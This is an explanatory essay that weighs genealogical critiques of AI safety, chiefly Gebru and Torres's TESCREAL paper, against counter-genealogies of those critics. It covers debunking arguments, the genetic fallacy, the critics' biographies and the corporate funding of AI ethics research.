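# Do genealogical critiques of AI safety also debunk its critics?

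## What do genealogical critiques of AI safety claim, and how can they be turned round?

A genealogical critique challenges an idea by tracing where it came from and whom it serves. Friedrich Nietzsche used the method against belief in God, and Michel Foucault later applied it to prisons, medicine and sexual morality. In recent years critics have applied it to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. They point to the field's founders, the billionaires who funded its early institutes, its ties with older movements, and the companies that gain when the public believes their products are immensely powerful. But the critics have founders, funders and interests too. If such a history counts against a belief, it should also count against theirs, unless the two cases differ in a relevant way.

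### The four camps

Four loose camps take part in the argument. AI safety advocates believe advanced AI could cause catastrophe, including human extinction, and work to prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is among the most pessimistic. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, took a milder position in 2023, when it asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. AI ethics scholars study harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power, and many of them distrust talk of extinction. Sceptics doubt that AI is, or will soon be, powerful enough to pose a catastrophic risk. Industry optimists, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, are investors, executives and their allies who want companies to build AI fast and think the safety fears are exaggerated.

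The camps overlap. Anthropic advocates for AI safety and also builds and sells AI systems. Elon Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's letter and founded an AI company, xAI, three months later, according to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*. Ethics scholars and sceptics overlap too. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on rival ideas of what a general machine intelligence would be, puts the computer scientist Yann LeCun in the same short list of sceptics as Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, two of the sharpest ethical critics of AI safety.

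### The TESCREAL paper

The best-known genealogical critique is *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement it attacks, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They wanted to explain why so many organisations are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed definition, but the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes autonomous systems "that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Gebru and Torres argue that seven ideologies drive the race to build AGI. The acronym TESCREAL lists these ideologies roughly in the order in which they appeared. Torres had already explained it to general readers in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

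| Ideology | What its adherents hold | Where it took shape |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to remake the human species, with longer lives, greater intelligence and perhaps new senses | Julian Huxley's writing of 1957; an organised movement from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order can expand without limit, given technology and free markets | The Extropy Institute, 1988 |
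| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring a "Singularity", after which change outruns human understanding | The word dates from 1991; Ray Kurzweil's bestseller followed in 2005 |
| Cosmism | Posthuman and machine minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason with less bias; many members put AI at the top of the world's problems | The website LessWrong, 2009 |
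| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation should settle how to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics | Oxford philosophers, in the 2010s |

The paper's main target is the attempt to build AGI. Safety advocates appear in it as one wing of the movement that wants AGI, at least eventually. In Truthdig, Torres places "doomers" such as Yudkowsky at one end of that movement, "accelerationists" such as Andreessen at the other, and the Future of Life Institute somewhere in between. Andreessen had put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. The critique therefore applies to some industry optimists as well as to the people whose fears they dismiss.

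*The TESCREAL Bundle* treats seven movements as one because, according to a summary with the same title (Jaiswal, 2025), they share four properties. They have common roots and overlapping membership. They share an eschatology, or doctrine about the last things, in which AGI will bring utopia or, if it goes wrong, doom. The paper also finds in them the discriminatory attitudes of the old eugenicists, above all a preoccupation with IQ. Finally, the bundle has great influence, much of it through money.

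Part of the evidence for the preoccupation with IQ comes from Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who described an internal score that took points off a candidate with an IQ of 100. The figures on money are easier to check. Globaia, working through the paper section by section, lists more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel to Yudkowsky's institute and $30 million from Open Philanthropy, an effective-altruist funder, to OpenAI. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding in 2021, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist whose exchange later collapsed in fraud.

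The claimed descent from eugenics runs through transhumanism. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by encouraging the "fit" to have children and preventing the "unfit" from having them. California carried out forced sterilisations from 1909 to 1979. Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. The rest of the claimed descent runs through people who moved from group to group. The Extropians were the first organised modern transhumanists, and both Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were active among them. Yudkowsky then started LessWrong, from which Rationalism grew. Torres describes effective altruism as what happens when Rationalists turn to ethics, and longtermism came out of effective altruism.

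On this account, a second wave of eugenics began around the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to "improve" people within a single generation. Its adherents deny any connection with the prejudices of the first wave, but Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres doubt this. Gebru's institute, DAIR, concludes on its web page *The TESCREAL Bundle* that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI".

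Some links in this chain are stronger than others. Huxley's part in both movements is well documented. The step to effective altruism is weaker, because that movement began with global poverty and people can join it without accepting the rest. This is Brennan's main complaint in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan objects that Torres treats the bundle as one creed, when many effective altruists accept the arguments about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. In Truthdig, Torres counts as a TESCREAList anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies", a phrase loose enough to include people who were merely on the same mailing list as well as those who share a doctrine.

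Brennan grants that the concept captures some shared assumptions. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about nearly everything that matters for policy, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant. So the history may be good evidence of premises that circulate in Silicon Valley, but weaker evidence of what any given safety advocate believes.

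Other genealogical critics leave eugenics aside and argue that people talk about AGI because they profit from doing so. As evidence, the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites a reported agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. This argument doesn't depend on the intellectual ancestry of the idea.

### An argument that needs no pedigree

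The TESCREAL paper also makes an argument that has nothing to do with eugenics. Its abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced, says that engineers can evaluate a system with specific applications by standard principles, but that nobody can appropriately test an undefined system like AGI for safety. The reasoning is roughly that engineers must know what a system is for and in what conditions people will use it before they can decide which cases to try and what counts as a failure. AGI is supposed to be for everything, so the list of cases has no end, and no number of good results on some of them can show that the whole system is safe.

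Globaia illustrates the point with Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on topics including crushed glass and antisemitism, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

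Someone who had never heard of Galton could make this argument against AGI builders, whatever the origins of their ideas. Whether it succeeds depends on facts about testing, such as whether engineers can examine a general system one danger at a time and how well good behaviour in tested cases predicts behaviour in untested ones. A safety advocate can also accept the argument in full. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt to AI research, and the claim that nobody can test AGI would support his position.

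In the abstract, the authors first argue that AGI is untestable, then ask why people in the field still treat building it as an unquestioned goal, and only then bring in eugenics. They use the history to explain a mistake for which they have already given separate grounds. That is reasonable, but it depends on those grounds. If the engineering argument fails, there may be no mistake to explain, and the authors would have to show from the history alone that something is wrong.

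### What a bad origin could show

Writers who tell such histories often leave the conclusion to the reader, who could draw at least four. A critic of the belief that advanced AI could cause human extinction might conclude that the belief is false, that it is unjustified whether or not it is true, that the people who hold it are unreliable sources, or that the agenda they build on it does harm.

These claims need different kinds of support. To show that the belief is false, a critic has to say something about AI, and a history of eugenics contains nothing about AI. The claim that the belief is unjustified rests on what philosophers call a debunking argument, which uses the causes of a belief to judge whether it is justified. Srinivasan (2015), in *Genealogy of Belief*, an Oxford lecture handout, defines such arguments this way and distinguishes two possible verdicts, either that the belief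 never had any justification or that it loses its justification once the believer learns where it came from. Neither verdict implies that the belief is false.

Distrusting the people who hold a view is useful mainly to readers who cannot follow the technical argument for it. They have to rely on someone else's judgement, so it is sensible to ask who pays that person. Readers who can follow the argument have much less need to ask, because a sound argument is still sound when the person making it owns shares in an AI company.

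To show that an agenda does harm, a critic needs evidence of its consequences. Globaia cites reporting in Time that Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. It also cites LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images for training image generators, which went offline in December 2023 after child sexual abuse material was found in it. These facts would be just as damning if Huxley had written nothing. At most, knowing the pedigree helps a critic decide where to look. An agenda may also do harm even if the belief behind it is true. If the danger of extinction were real, a company could still use it as cover.

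Gebru and Torres argue mainly about harm and distrust. In their abstract, they describe systems that hurt marginalised groups and centralise power, and people who use the language of safety "to evade accountability". The abstract does not claim that AI could never cause extinction. Srinivasan suspects that ethical unease often lies behind debunking arguments, and asks whether debunkers should then criticise people for how they act on their beliefs and treat those who disagree, rather than for holding those beliefs.

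### The genetic fallacy and the off-track process

Judging a belief only by its origin is called the genetic fallacy, a term that comes from the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. For example, German scientists of the Nazi period were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer. Hitler hated smoking and gave his own money to an institute that researched its dangers, and Nazi Germany was the first country to pass a public smoking ban. When Western governments considered bans much later, the tobacco industry was quick to bring up this history. But the evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming and does not depend on Nazi ideology, and researchers would have found the link even if the Nazi party had never existed. When independent evidence settles a question, the origin of a belief is irrelevant to whether anyone should hold it.

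Where no such evidence exists, the origin can matter a great deal. The philosopher Guy Kahane calls a way of forming beliefs off-track if it would produce the same belief whether or not that belief was true. Take a séance with a Ouija board. The glass slides between letters, spelling out words, and the sitters credit a spirit because they are sure that nobody is pushing. Psychologists explain the movement by tiny muscle actions that the sitters don't notice. Those actions would move the glass in the same way if there were no spirits, so although spirits might still exist, the moving glass gives the sitters no reason to think so.

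Srinivasan lays out the matching argument in three steps. First, given where the belief came from, a person would hold it even if it were false. Second, a belief that someone would hold even if it were false is not knowledge. Third, this belief is therefore not knowledge. The second step is a problem because it may also rule out a great many ordinary beliefs. The first depends on how the person came to believe. If their method put them in touch with the facts, they would have had to use a different method in a world without those facts, so what they would have believed there is little reason to doubt the method they used here. A debunker therefore has to look at how safety advocates reasoned, and the origins of their groups are weak evidence of that.

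In the case of AI, the debunker would have to show that people in these movements would fear extinction whatever AI systems turned out to be like. Some of the history supports this. A movement that expects a machine to bring paradise can easily imagine one bringing hell, and Bostrom was calling doom the "default outcome" of a misaligned AGI (one whose aims conflict with human ones) as early as 2014, before anyone had built systems of the present kind. However, later evidence can still confirm or contradict an early forecast.

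But the same history produced Andreessen, who puts the probability of doom very low. A shared background cannot explain why Bostrom was worried and Andreessen is not. It might explain premises they share, such as the expectation that AI will transform everything, and a debunking argument is stronger against those. Brennan thinks the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about "factual matters". Anyone who believes that AI might cause extinction within thirty years will worry more about it than about climate change, whether or not they are a longtermist.

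The comparison with tobacco is also limited, because no evidence like the cancer studies settles whether AI will cause extinction. The belief that it will is a forecast of something that has never happened, so the belief's origins are still somewhat relevant, unlike those of smoking bans. They matter more the more the case for danger relies on trust in the people making it, rather than on arguments and experiments that outsiders could check.

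A defender of AI safety may also turn the genealogy round on the critic, without arguing about machines, in three ways. The defender can reply with a tu quoque (Latin for "you too"), a counter-genealogy arguing that the critic's views also have founders, funders and interests behind them and are open to the same charge. The defender can argue instead that the critique is self-undermining, because if a social origin is enough to discredit a belief, it also discredits the critic's belief in that principle. Or the defender can object that the principle discredits too much, since all beliefs have a history, including many that the critic does not intend to give up.

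## Where does the TESCREAL critique itself come from?

Before Gebru and Torres wrote their paper, Torres had spent about a decade believing in the ideas it attacks, while Gebru had researched discrimination in commercial AI. Anyone who uses their genealogical method against them has to consider each separately, because a suspicion that applies to a former believer may not apply to someone who was never in the movement.

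### Torres inside the movement

Torres grew up in a very religious community that often talked about the rapture, the Antichrist and Armageddon, and lost their faith at 19 or 20. In 2023 they told Hayes, host of Truthout's podcast *Movement Memos*, that losing it left "a religion shaped hole", which transhumanism later filled. They discovered transhumanism around 2005 through Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, and at first it horrified them. Kurzweil, a famous optimist, put humanity's chance of surviving the century at probably better than even. Torres thought it would be safer not to build the technologies Kurzweil described, as Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had argued in Wired in 2000.

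They joined because they came to believe that nobody could stop technological progress and that the best anyone could do was steer it, which the transhumanists were at least trying to do. By their own account, their reluctance turned into enthusiasm over about six years.

"Oh, I would definitely say I was a TESCREAList," Torres told Midlane (2025) in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, an interview for the socialist magazine Tribune. Torres's online CV lists a 2009 article on transhumanism and progress, a 2017 book called *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing: An Introduction to Existential Risks*, and a 2018 chapter on controlling superintelligence in a volume on AI safety. In this literature, an existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Torres also visited two of the field's main centres, the Future of Humanity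 Institute in Oxford for four days in 2017 and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge from March to June 2019. They worked as a research assistant to Kurzweil on his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

Torres told Midlane that they left Cambridge thinking "Something's not right here". They first criticised longtermism in public at the end of that year. The change was fairly quick, since one of their 2019 talks at the Cambridge centre argued for making the survival of the human lineage a global priority. Their Aeon essay *Against Longtermism*, which made them known as a critic, followed in 2021.

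Torres gave Hayes two reasons for the break. The first, which Torres called "very embarrassing", was that they had started to read scholars who were not white men. They came to think the movement's picture of utopia was impoverished because it took nothing from Indigenous, Muslim, feminist or disability-rights ideas about the future. The second was the history of utopian movements that turned violent. Torres found that many of these movements combined a vision of paradise with a morality in which the end can justify the means, and saw the same combination in longtermism.

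Torres left because they stopped believing that the promised future was worth having and began to fear what people might do to reach it. Neither reason concerns what AI systems can do. Their departure is therefore evidence about the movement, but hardly any evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Torres did not change their mind on that question.

### Gebru, Google and DAIR

Gebru became known for *Gender Shades* (2018), a study she wrote with the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini. They tested three commercial programs that classify a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. Gebru then co-led Google's AI ethics team. She left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Managers wanted her either to withdraw the paper or to publish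 it without the names of Google's staff. Gebru says Google fired her, but Google said it had accepted her resignation.

A year later Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center and Open Society. The Rockefeller Foundation later gave money too. In the Guardian in December 2021, Gebru wrote that if she spoke up and antagonised a funder, she would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own. She objected that the same people set the agenda for big technology companies, research, government and nonprofits, and she wanted governments to pay for alternatives.

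Gebru was publishing on harms from AI two years before she lost her job at Google, and she lost it over a paper that already criticised the kind of system Google was building. An unfriendly genealogist therefore cannot attribute all her criticism of technology companies to resentment at being pushed out of one. Resentment might still have made her later work harsher, including the TESCREAL paper, which does criticise her former employer's work, since Google owns DeepMind, one of the laboratories trying to build AGI. To use this against the paper, a critic would have to point to claims in it that the evidence does not support and that resentment would explain.

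### What a convert's word is worth

Torres is a harder case because people who leave a movement and then campaign against it know things that outsiders don't, but also have reasons to make it look bad. Before arguing against the critique, Brennan remarks that TESCREALism is "a personal issue" for Torres. Readers could take this as a warning about bias or as a description of expertise.

Sociologists of religion have argued about the same problem for decades, mostly over groups such as the Unification Church. Bryan Wilson held that neither scholars nor courts could readily rely on apostates, because someone who has left must justify both joining and leaving, and a story of deception and escape justifies both. David Bromley used the word "apostate" more narrowly, for a person who changes sides in an already polarised conflict and joins the organised opposition. Most people who leave a movement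 don't join its opponents. One former believer in the Singularity wrote online that little seemed to be happening with the technologies, that other problems had become more pressing, and that the identity had stopped being useful. Conferences rarely invite such people to speak, so the public hears from a skewed selection of former members.

Former members' accounts of a group also depend on whom they associate with after leaving. In Trudy Solomon's 1981 survey of former Unification Church members, those in closer contact with anti-cult groups were more likely to describe their time in the church as brainwashing. But Benjamin Zablocki compared the accounts of people who had left religious communities with those of people who had stayed, and found the leavers no less reliable. That should not be very surprising, since people who stay also have a choice to justify.

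Torres fits Bromley's narrow description. When Midlane asked why they had started a podcast on the subject, Torres answered "To destroy the TESCREAL movement!", and then conceded that this was "a bit too grandiose". Their CV for recent years consists largely of talks, articles and interviews against the bundle, and a scholar with that record would have something to lose by deciding that the bundle was harmless.

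But Torres also had a stake in the opposite conclusion before 2019, having written a textbook on existential risk. In *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, Torres told Robinson that effective altruism had $46.1 billion in committed funding before Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in 2022. A philosopher looking for an easy career would have had good reason to stay. This makes it less likely that Torres left to advance their career, though it doesn't rule out resentment.

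A more useful approach is to sort Torres's claims by how much trust each requires. Torres says that Bostrom, in the 2002 paper that introduced the idea of existential risk, listed "dysgenic pressures" among the dangers, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children than more intelligent people. Torres knew where to find the passage from their years in the movement, but anyone can check it in the paper, and Torres's motives are then irrelevant.

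Other claims rest on what Torres saw. They told Midlane that just about everybody they knew in the community wore a tag with instructions for freezing the body after death. This first-hand account is probably true of the people Torres knew, but those people may not have been typical. Torres's claim that "pretty much everybody in this community are 'IQ realists'" covers thousands of people Torres never met. Carla Cremer, another former member, gives that claim some support with her account of the internal score. A survey of members would be far better evidence than either account.

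Claims about hidden motives require the most trust from readers. A former member's report of what colleagues said in private would be valuable. But when Torres says what leading figures really want, the evidence is mostly published writings, which readers can interpret as well as Torres can.

Torres's record of treating the other side fairly is mixed, whereas one would expect someone who was mainly settling a score to caricature the other side and give it no credit. When Robinson began by asking for a fair statement of effective altruism, Torres gave one that an effective altruist could accept. It started from Peter Singer's argument that anyone who would ruin a suit to save a drowning child should also give money to save distant children. Torres added that the spirit behind the approach was something "one might even applaud". When Midlane asked about longtermism, Torres credited it with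 making it a little more acceptable to care about the distant future.

Brennan, however, complains that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them. One explanation that doesn't involve malice is that Torres is generalizing from experience. Torres held most of the seven beliefs, and moved from religion to transhumanism to the study of extinction in the order that the TESCREAL genealogy would predict. Insiders can easily mistake their own path through a movement for the only one, but an effective altruist who started with malaria nets has a different history.

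### Counter-genealogies in print

Some defenders have looked beyond the lives of Gebru and Torres and written a history of the critique itself. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), James Hughes and Eli Sennesh say that it belongs to a long tradition of conspiracy analysis, which explains events by tracing connections between members of an elite. They also say that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing, which Gebru and Torres leave out. Hughes and Sennesh share some of the criticisms of the ideologies, and more of those of the billionaires, but they want a futurism of the left and think the wholesale attack makes one harder to build. They were still making this case in 2025 on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times*, which identifies Hughes as director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and Sennesh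 as a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University.

Hughes and Sennesh's views have a genealogy too. In 2004, Hughes founded his institute with Bostrom and became executive director of the World Transhumanist Association, a post he held until 2006. The institute's journal once published both sides of this dispute, including a 2009 article on transhumanism by Torres.

The charge of conspiracy thinking is the weaker half of the essay. A conspiracy theory normally alleges secret coordination, whereas the evidence for the TESCREAL bundle consists mostly of books, mailing lists, grants and memberships that anyone can look up. When the essay circulated among effective altruists, one of them replied that most of the labels plainly apply to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and that grouping people loosely and unflatteringly is not the same as accusing them of a plot. The overlaps are documented, but people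 remember them as larger than they are. The same reader said that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had a whole chapter on improving human intelligence by selective breeding. Another reader checked and found one paragraph on it, in which Bostrom mentioned the moral and political obstacles and moved on to genetic technology.

Some of Torres's language does invite the charge. They told Robinson that longtermists had been working "somewhat behind the scenes to infiltrate the governments", and people tend to use "infiltrate" for movements they dislike. Brennan points out that every social movement does the things Torres objects to, such as advising governments, raising money and coaching people to talk to journalists.

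The point about progressive wings is stronger, but only against some conclusions. If transhumanism has always included socialists and feminists, then being a transhumanist is weak evidence of someone's views on race or class, and so of bigotry. But a progressive wing does not disprove the link with eugenics, because many early eugenicists were progressives. Julian Huxley himself co-wrote a book against Nazi race theory in 1935. A full history of left-wing futurism also would not show whether anyone can test an AGI for safety, since the argument about testing never depended on the politics of transhumanists.

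*The Great Idolatry*, an online essay, is a far more ambitious attempt. It tries to do to Gebru and Torres what they did to Silicon Valley. It calls the ideology behind their critique "R9PRESENTATIONALism", an acronym it coins for 23 qualities. Nine of these begin with P, including "participatory", "performative" and "particularist".

The critique's claimed descent starts in the Reformation, when Jesuits, and later some royalist Anglicans, attacked the Calvinists for denying free will and despising ritual, beauty and custom. After the French Revolution, conservatives made the same complaints against the Enlightenment. Nineteenth-century Romantic writers and artists adopted the hostility to machines, markets and calculation, and by the 1960s activists had brought it to the political left, where people forgot its origins in the defence of monarchy and church. On this account, when Torres objects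 to a movement that promises paradise through technology, they are repeating an old Catholic argument against Protestants who promised it through faith.

One reader on a forum for effective altruists asked in earnest whether the essay was satire, and another thought it worked better as satire than as history. A third found it fascinating and asked how anyone could check whether it was true. The author admitted that the post should have cited its sources more diligently and promised to do so in later instalments. The essay includes warnings that it is "a hugely oversimplified summary" and that its author is "not an expert".

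If every step is correct, some phrases of the secular left began as Catholic polemic. That would be interesting, and it might embarrass a critic who believed they came from Marx, but it would have no bearing on how much Kenyan workers earned for labelling abusive text, or on whether engineers can test a system that has no defined purpose. The author comes close to saying this about the other side. Gebru and Torres describe TESCREALism as a kind of religion, and the author asks why that should count against it, when most people who make the charge tolerate religion everywhere else.

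The essay also shows how easy it is to construct a long genealogy. Ideas have many ancestors, and the further back a historian goes, the more there are to choose from. Someone who goes back four centuries and counts influences that the believers themselves have never noticed can find a reactionary among almost anyone's intellectual ancestors. If the method would find a disreputable ancestor for any belief, finding one for this belief is not informative.

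The TESCREAL genealogy is partly open to the same objection, since it reaches back to Galton in 1883. *The Great Idolatry* notes that it also leaves out William Godwin, the radical philosopher who speculated in the 1790s that human beings might one day stop dying, and who would have made a more respectable ancestor for transhumanism. But the recent part of the chain is much better supported. Yudkowsky's path from the Extropians to LessWrong is on record, and he can confirm it himself. Direct membership like his is better evidence of influence than a likeness between arguments two hundred years apart, and *The Great Idolatry* concedes that Gebru and Torres may not know that they are using religious ideas.

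### A critic who also wants to stop AI

Torres rejects the intellectual world that Yudkowsky comes from, but the two agree on a policy, at least for now. This is especially awkward for anyone who wants to infer people's conclusions from their intellectual origins. Andreessen comes from the same world as Yudkowsky and wants the opposite of what he wants. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. In a passage that Brennan quotes, Torres writes that if advanced technologies go on developing at the present rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Elsewhere Torres proposes slowing down or entirely halting technological innovation.

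Torres has attacked Yudkowsky for being willing to risk nuclear war to enforce a ban. Brennan replies that a worldwide moratorium needs enforcement, and cannot see how Torres would manage it without the threat of force. Brennan also argues that Torres has a utopia too, one of humility and attunement to nature, and that the dispute is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like". Brennan ends the essay by saying that the critique comes from "a complete rejection of technological progress". That is itself a small genealogical argument, and it has the usual weakness, because someone who likes technology could make the same criticisms of Bostrom's 2002 paper and be right. Brennan also concedes that Torres may be overstating their own position and may only want to avoid technologies with an outsized risk.

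In 2005, before joining the movement, Torres already thought it would be better not to build these technologies. They gave up this view when they decided that progress could not be stopped, and returned to a version of it after leaving. This history makes it less likely that the agreement has a genealogical explanation, in which Torres kept the old fear after dropping the old hope. Still, Torres first got the fear from a book by Kurzweil, so it was never wholly independent of the tradition. Torres's support for a moratorium is therefore weaker as a second opinion than the same support from someone who had never read the transhumanists.

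After leaving, Torres went on arguing that AI might end humanity. In August 2022, almost three years after first publicly criticizing longtermism, they wrote in the Washington Post that an artificial superintelligence could cause human extinction. Tangermann's report on the piece for Futurism, *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, overstated the argument in its headline by calling extinction likely. In a longer Salon essay that month, *Would artificial superintelligence lead to the end of life on Earth* (2022), Torres reasoned that because risk is the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, even a low probability of total annihilation makes a "sky-high risk".

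Torres criticises longtermists for this same arithmetic, in which they multiply small probabilities by enormous numbers of future people. But the loss in the Salon essay is humanity and the rest of life on Earth, whereas a longtermist may also count 10^58 digital people who do not yet exist. With a loss that large, almost any probability above zero is enough to win the argument. The probability has to be higher to justify worry about eight billion people, so the facts about AI still matter. Even so, the essay shows that Torres kept some of longtermism's method after giving up its goals.

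Ten months later Torres seemed to take the opposite side. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, replied that the leading figures who gave such warnings were not really concerned with the fate of actual humans. The two positions are compatible because "extinction" has two meanings in the dispute. Torres describes Bostrom as defining an existential risk as anything that would prevent a technological utopia among the stars. If posthumans or machines replaced humanity and built that utopia, some transhumanists would consider it a success, while Torres would consider it extinction.

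Torres pressed this point through 2025. In June, they warned in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* that when Silicon Valley's ideologues express fear of extinction, "they don't mean what they want you to think they mean". A month later, Torres (2025) opened *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* with an interview in which the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, and Thiel hesitated. The example is telling about Thiel but much less so about safety advocates, many of whom are afraid of dying along with their families and have no plans to colonize the galaxy.

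In October 2025 Torres wrote an article about Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, whose new book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. According to Truthdig's summary of the article, Torres accused the two of hiding "their radical transhumanist agenda" behind a concern for safety. The accusation is somewhat relevant to policy, because someone who hopes to build a superintelligence eventually will want to lift a ban once it seems safe, while Torres may never want to lift it. But it is not relevant to whether a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, as the book's title claims. Three years earlier, Torres had asked readers of the Washington Post to take that danger seriously.

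## Who funds AI ethics scholars and sceptics, and what do they stand to gain?

Most AI ethics scholars have never belonged to a transhumanist movement, as Torres did, or lost a job at Google, as Gebru did. But many work in universities, where the companies whose products they study fund a good deal of research. Some of the best evidence about this funding comes from AI ethics scholars themselves, who began publishing unflattering histories of their field around 2019.

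### Counting company money

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) asked how many computer science professors had taken money from big technology companies. They listed the 267 professors in tenure-track research posts at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, then searched their websites and CVs for grants or awards from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. They counted 49 of the professors as working on AI ethics because they had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

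For 16 of the 49, the websites gave too little information to decide. Nineteen of the other 33 (58 per cent) had received company money directly at some point in their careers. Abdalla and Abdalla then also counted anyone who had ever worked for one of the companies, even as an intern, or whose doctoral or postdoctoral work a company had helped to pay for. On this wider count, 32 of the 33 had a financial tie.

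Their method probably pushes these percentages up. A single Google award listed on a web page counts as a yes, but a no requires a CV detailed enough to rule out such awards, so professors without company money are more likely to be classed as unknown. The share would be 39 per cent if none of the 16 unknowns had taken money directly, and 71 per cent if all of them had. The count also leaves out the philosophers, lawyers and sociologists who work on AI ethics outside computer science departments.

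Among professors working on AI of any kind, 48 of the 83 with known funding had taken company money, which is also 58 per cent. So the companies were funding AI research in general, and nothing in these figures suggests that they singled out ethics. The figures describe four rich departments before ChatGPT existed, so they can't be relied on to describe the field in 2026.

### What the tobacco comparison can bear

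Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with cigarette makers. In 1954, the cigarette makers bought a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with those who protect public health. They also set up a research council, which by 1986 claimed over $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. The people who controlled the money, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and preferred research that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping birds as pets. Litigation revealed the motive behind the funding in 1998.

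Abdalla and Abdalla have no such documents about the technology companies, and they say they cannot prove any intention to manipulate academics. They argue that money can steer research without any such intention. Professors who need grants propose projects that a funder is likely to approve, and people who spend years around a company's idea of ethics tend to absorb it. The closest equivalent to the tobacco files is the leaked Google documents in which the company's scientists were instructed to "strike a positive tone". These are good evidence about tone in papers by Google's staff, some evidence about professors who write papers with those staff, and much weaker evidence about a professor who received a Google grant and worked alone.

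They also admit that they chose tobacco partly for its effect on readers. Academics who saw early versions of the paper insisted that peer review was enough protection, and engaged more critically once they had the comparison with cigarettes in mind. The comparison may be a fair way to get people to notice a conflict of interest, since medical journals had peer review too. But disgust at cigarette companies is not evidence about Google, and the authors concede that harm from AI is harder to establish than a death from smoking.

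Mohamed Abdalla criticised Google even though he had once interned there, as he declares in the paper. The internship would put him among the people with financial ties on his own wider count. Google has used the same kind of argument to defend itself. When the Campaign for Accountability published research critical of Google, the company questioned it on the ground that Oracle, which had a commercial interest in hurting Google, had funded the group.

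### How companies came to talk about ethics

Rodrigo Ochigame's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), published in The Intercept, tries to explain what the companies got for their money, which a count of grants cannot show. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, whose director, Joichi Ito, helped run a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI. Ochigame left the lab in August 2019, just after Ito apologised for his ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

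Ochigame argues that talk of "ethical AI" suited companies that wanted to avoid bans. A company can keep selling its products under voluntary principles, or under a law that makes it test them for bias, but a ban takes away the market. A large company may even prefer a testing law to no law, because it can afford the specialists that compliance requires. In 2019 San Francisco and three other cities passed bans on facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that required tests for bias. Research on making the technology fairer can help Microsoft argue for the milder law, whatever the researcher intended. A company can take *Gender Shades*, Gebru and Buolamwini's study, as a reason to improve its software, and a city council can take it as a reason to ban the technology.

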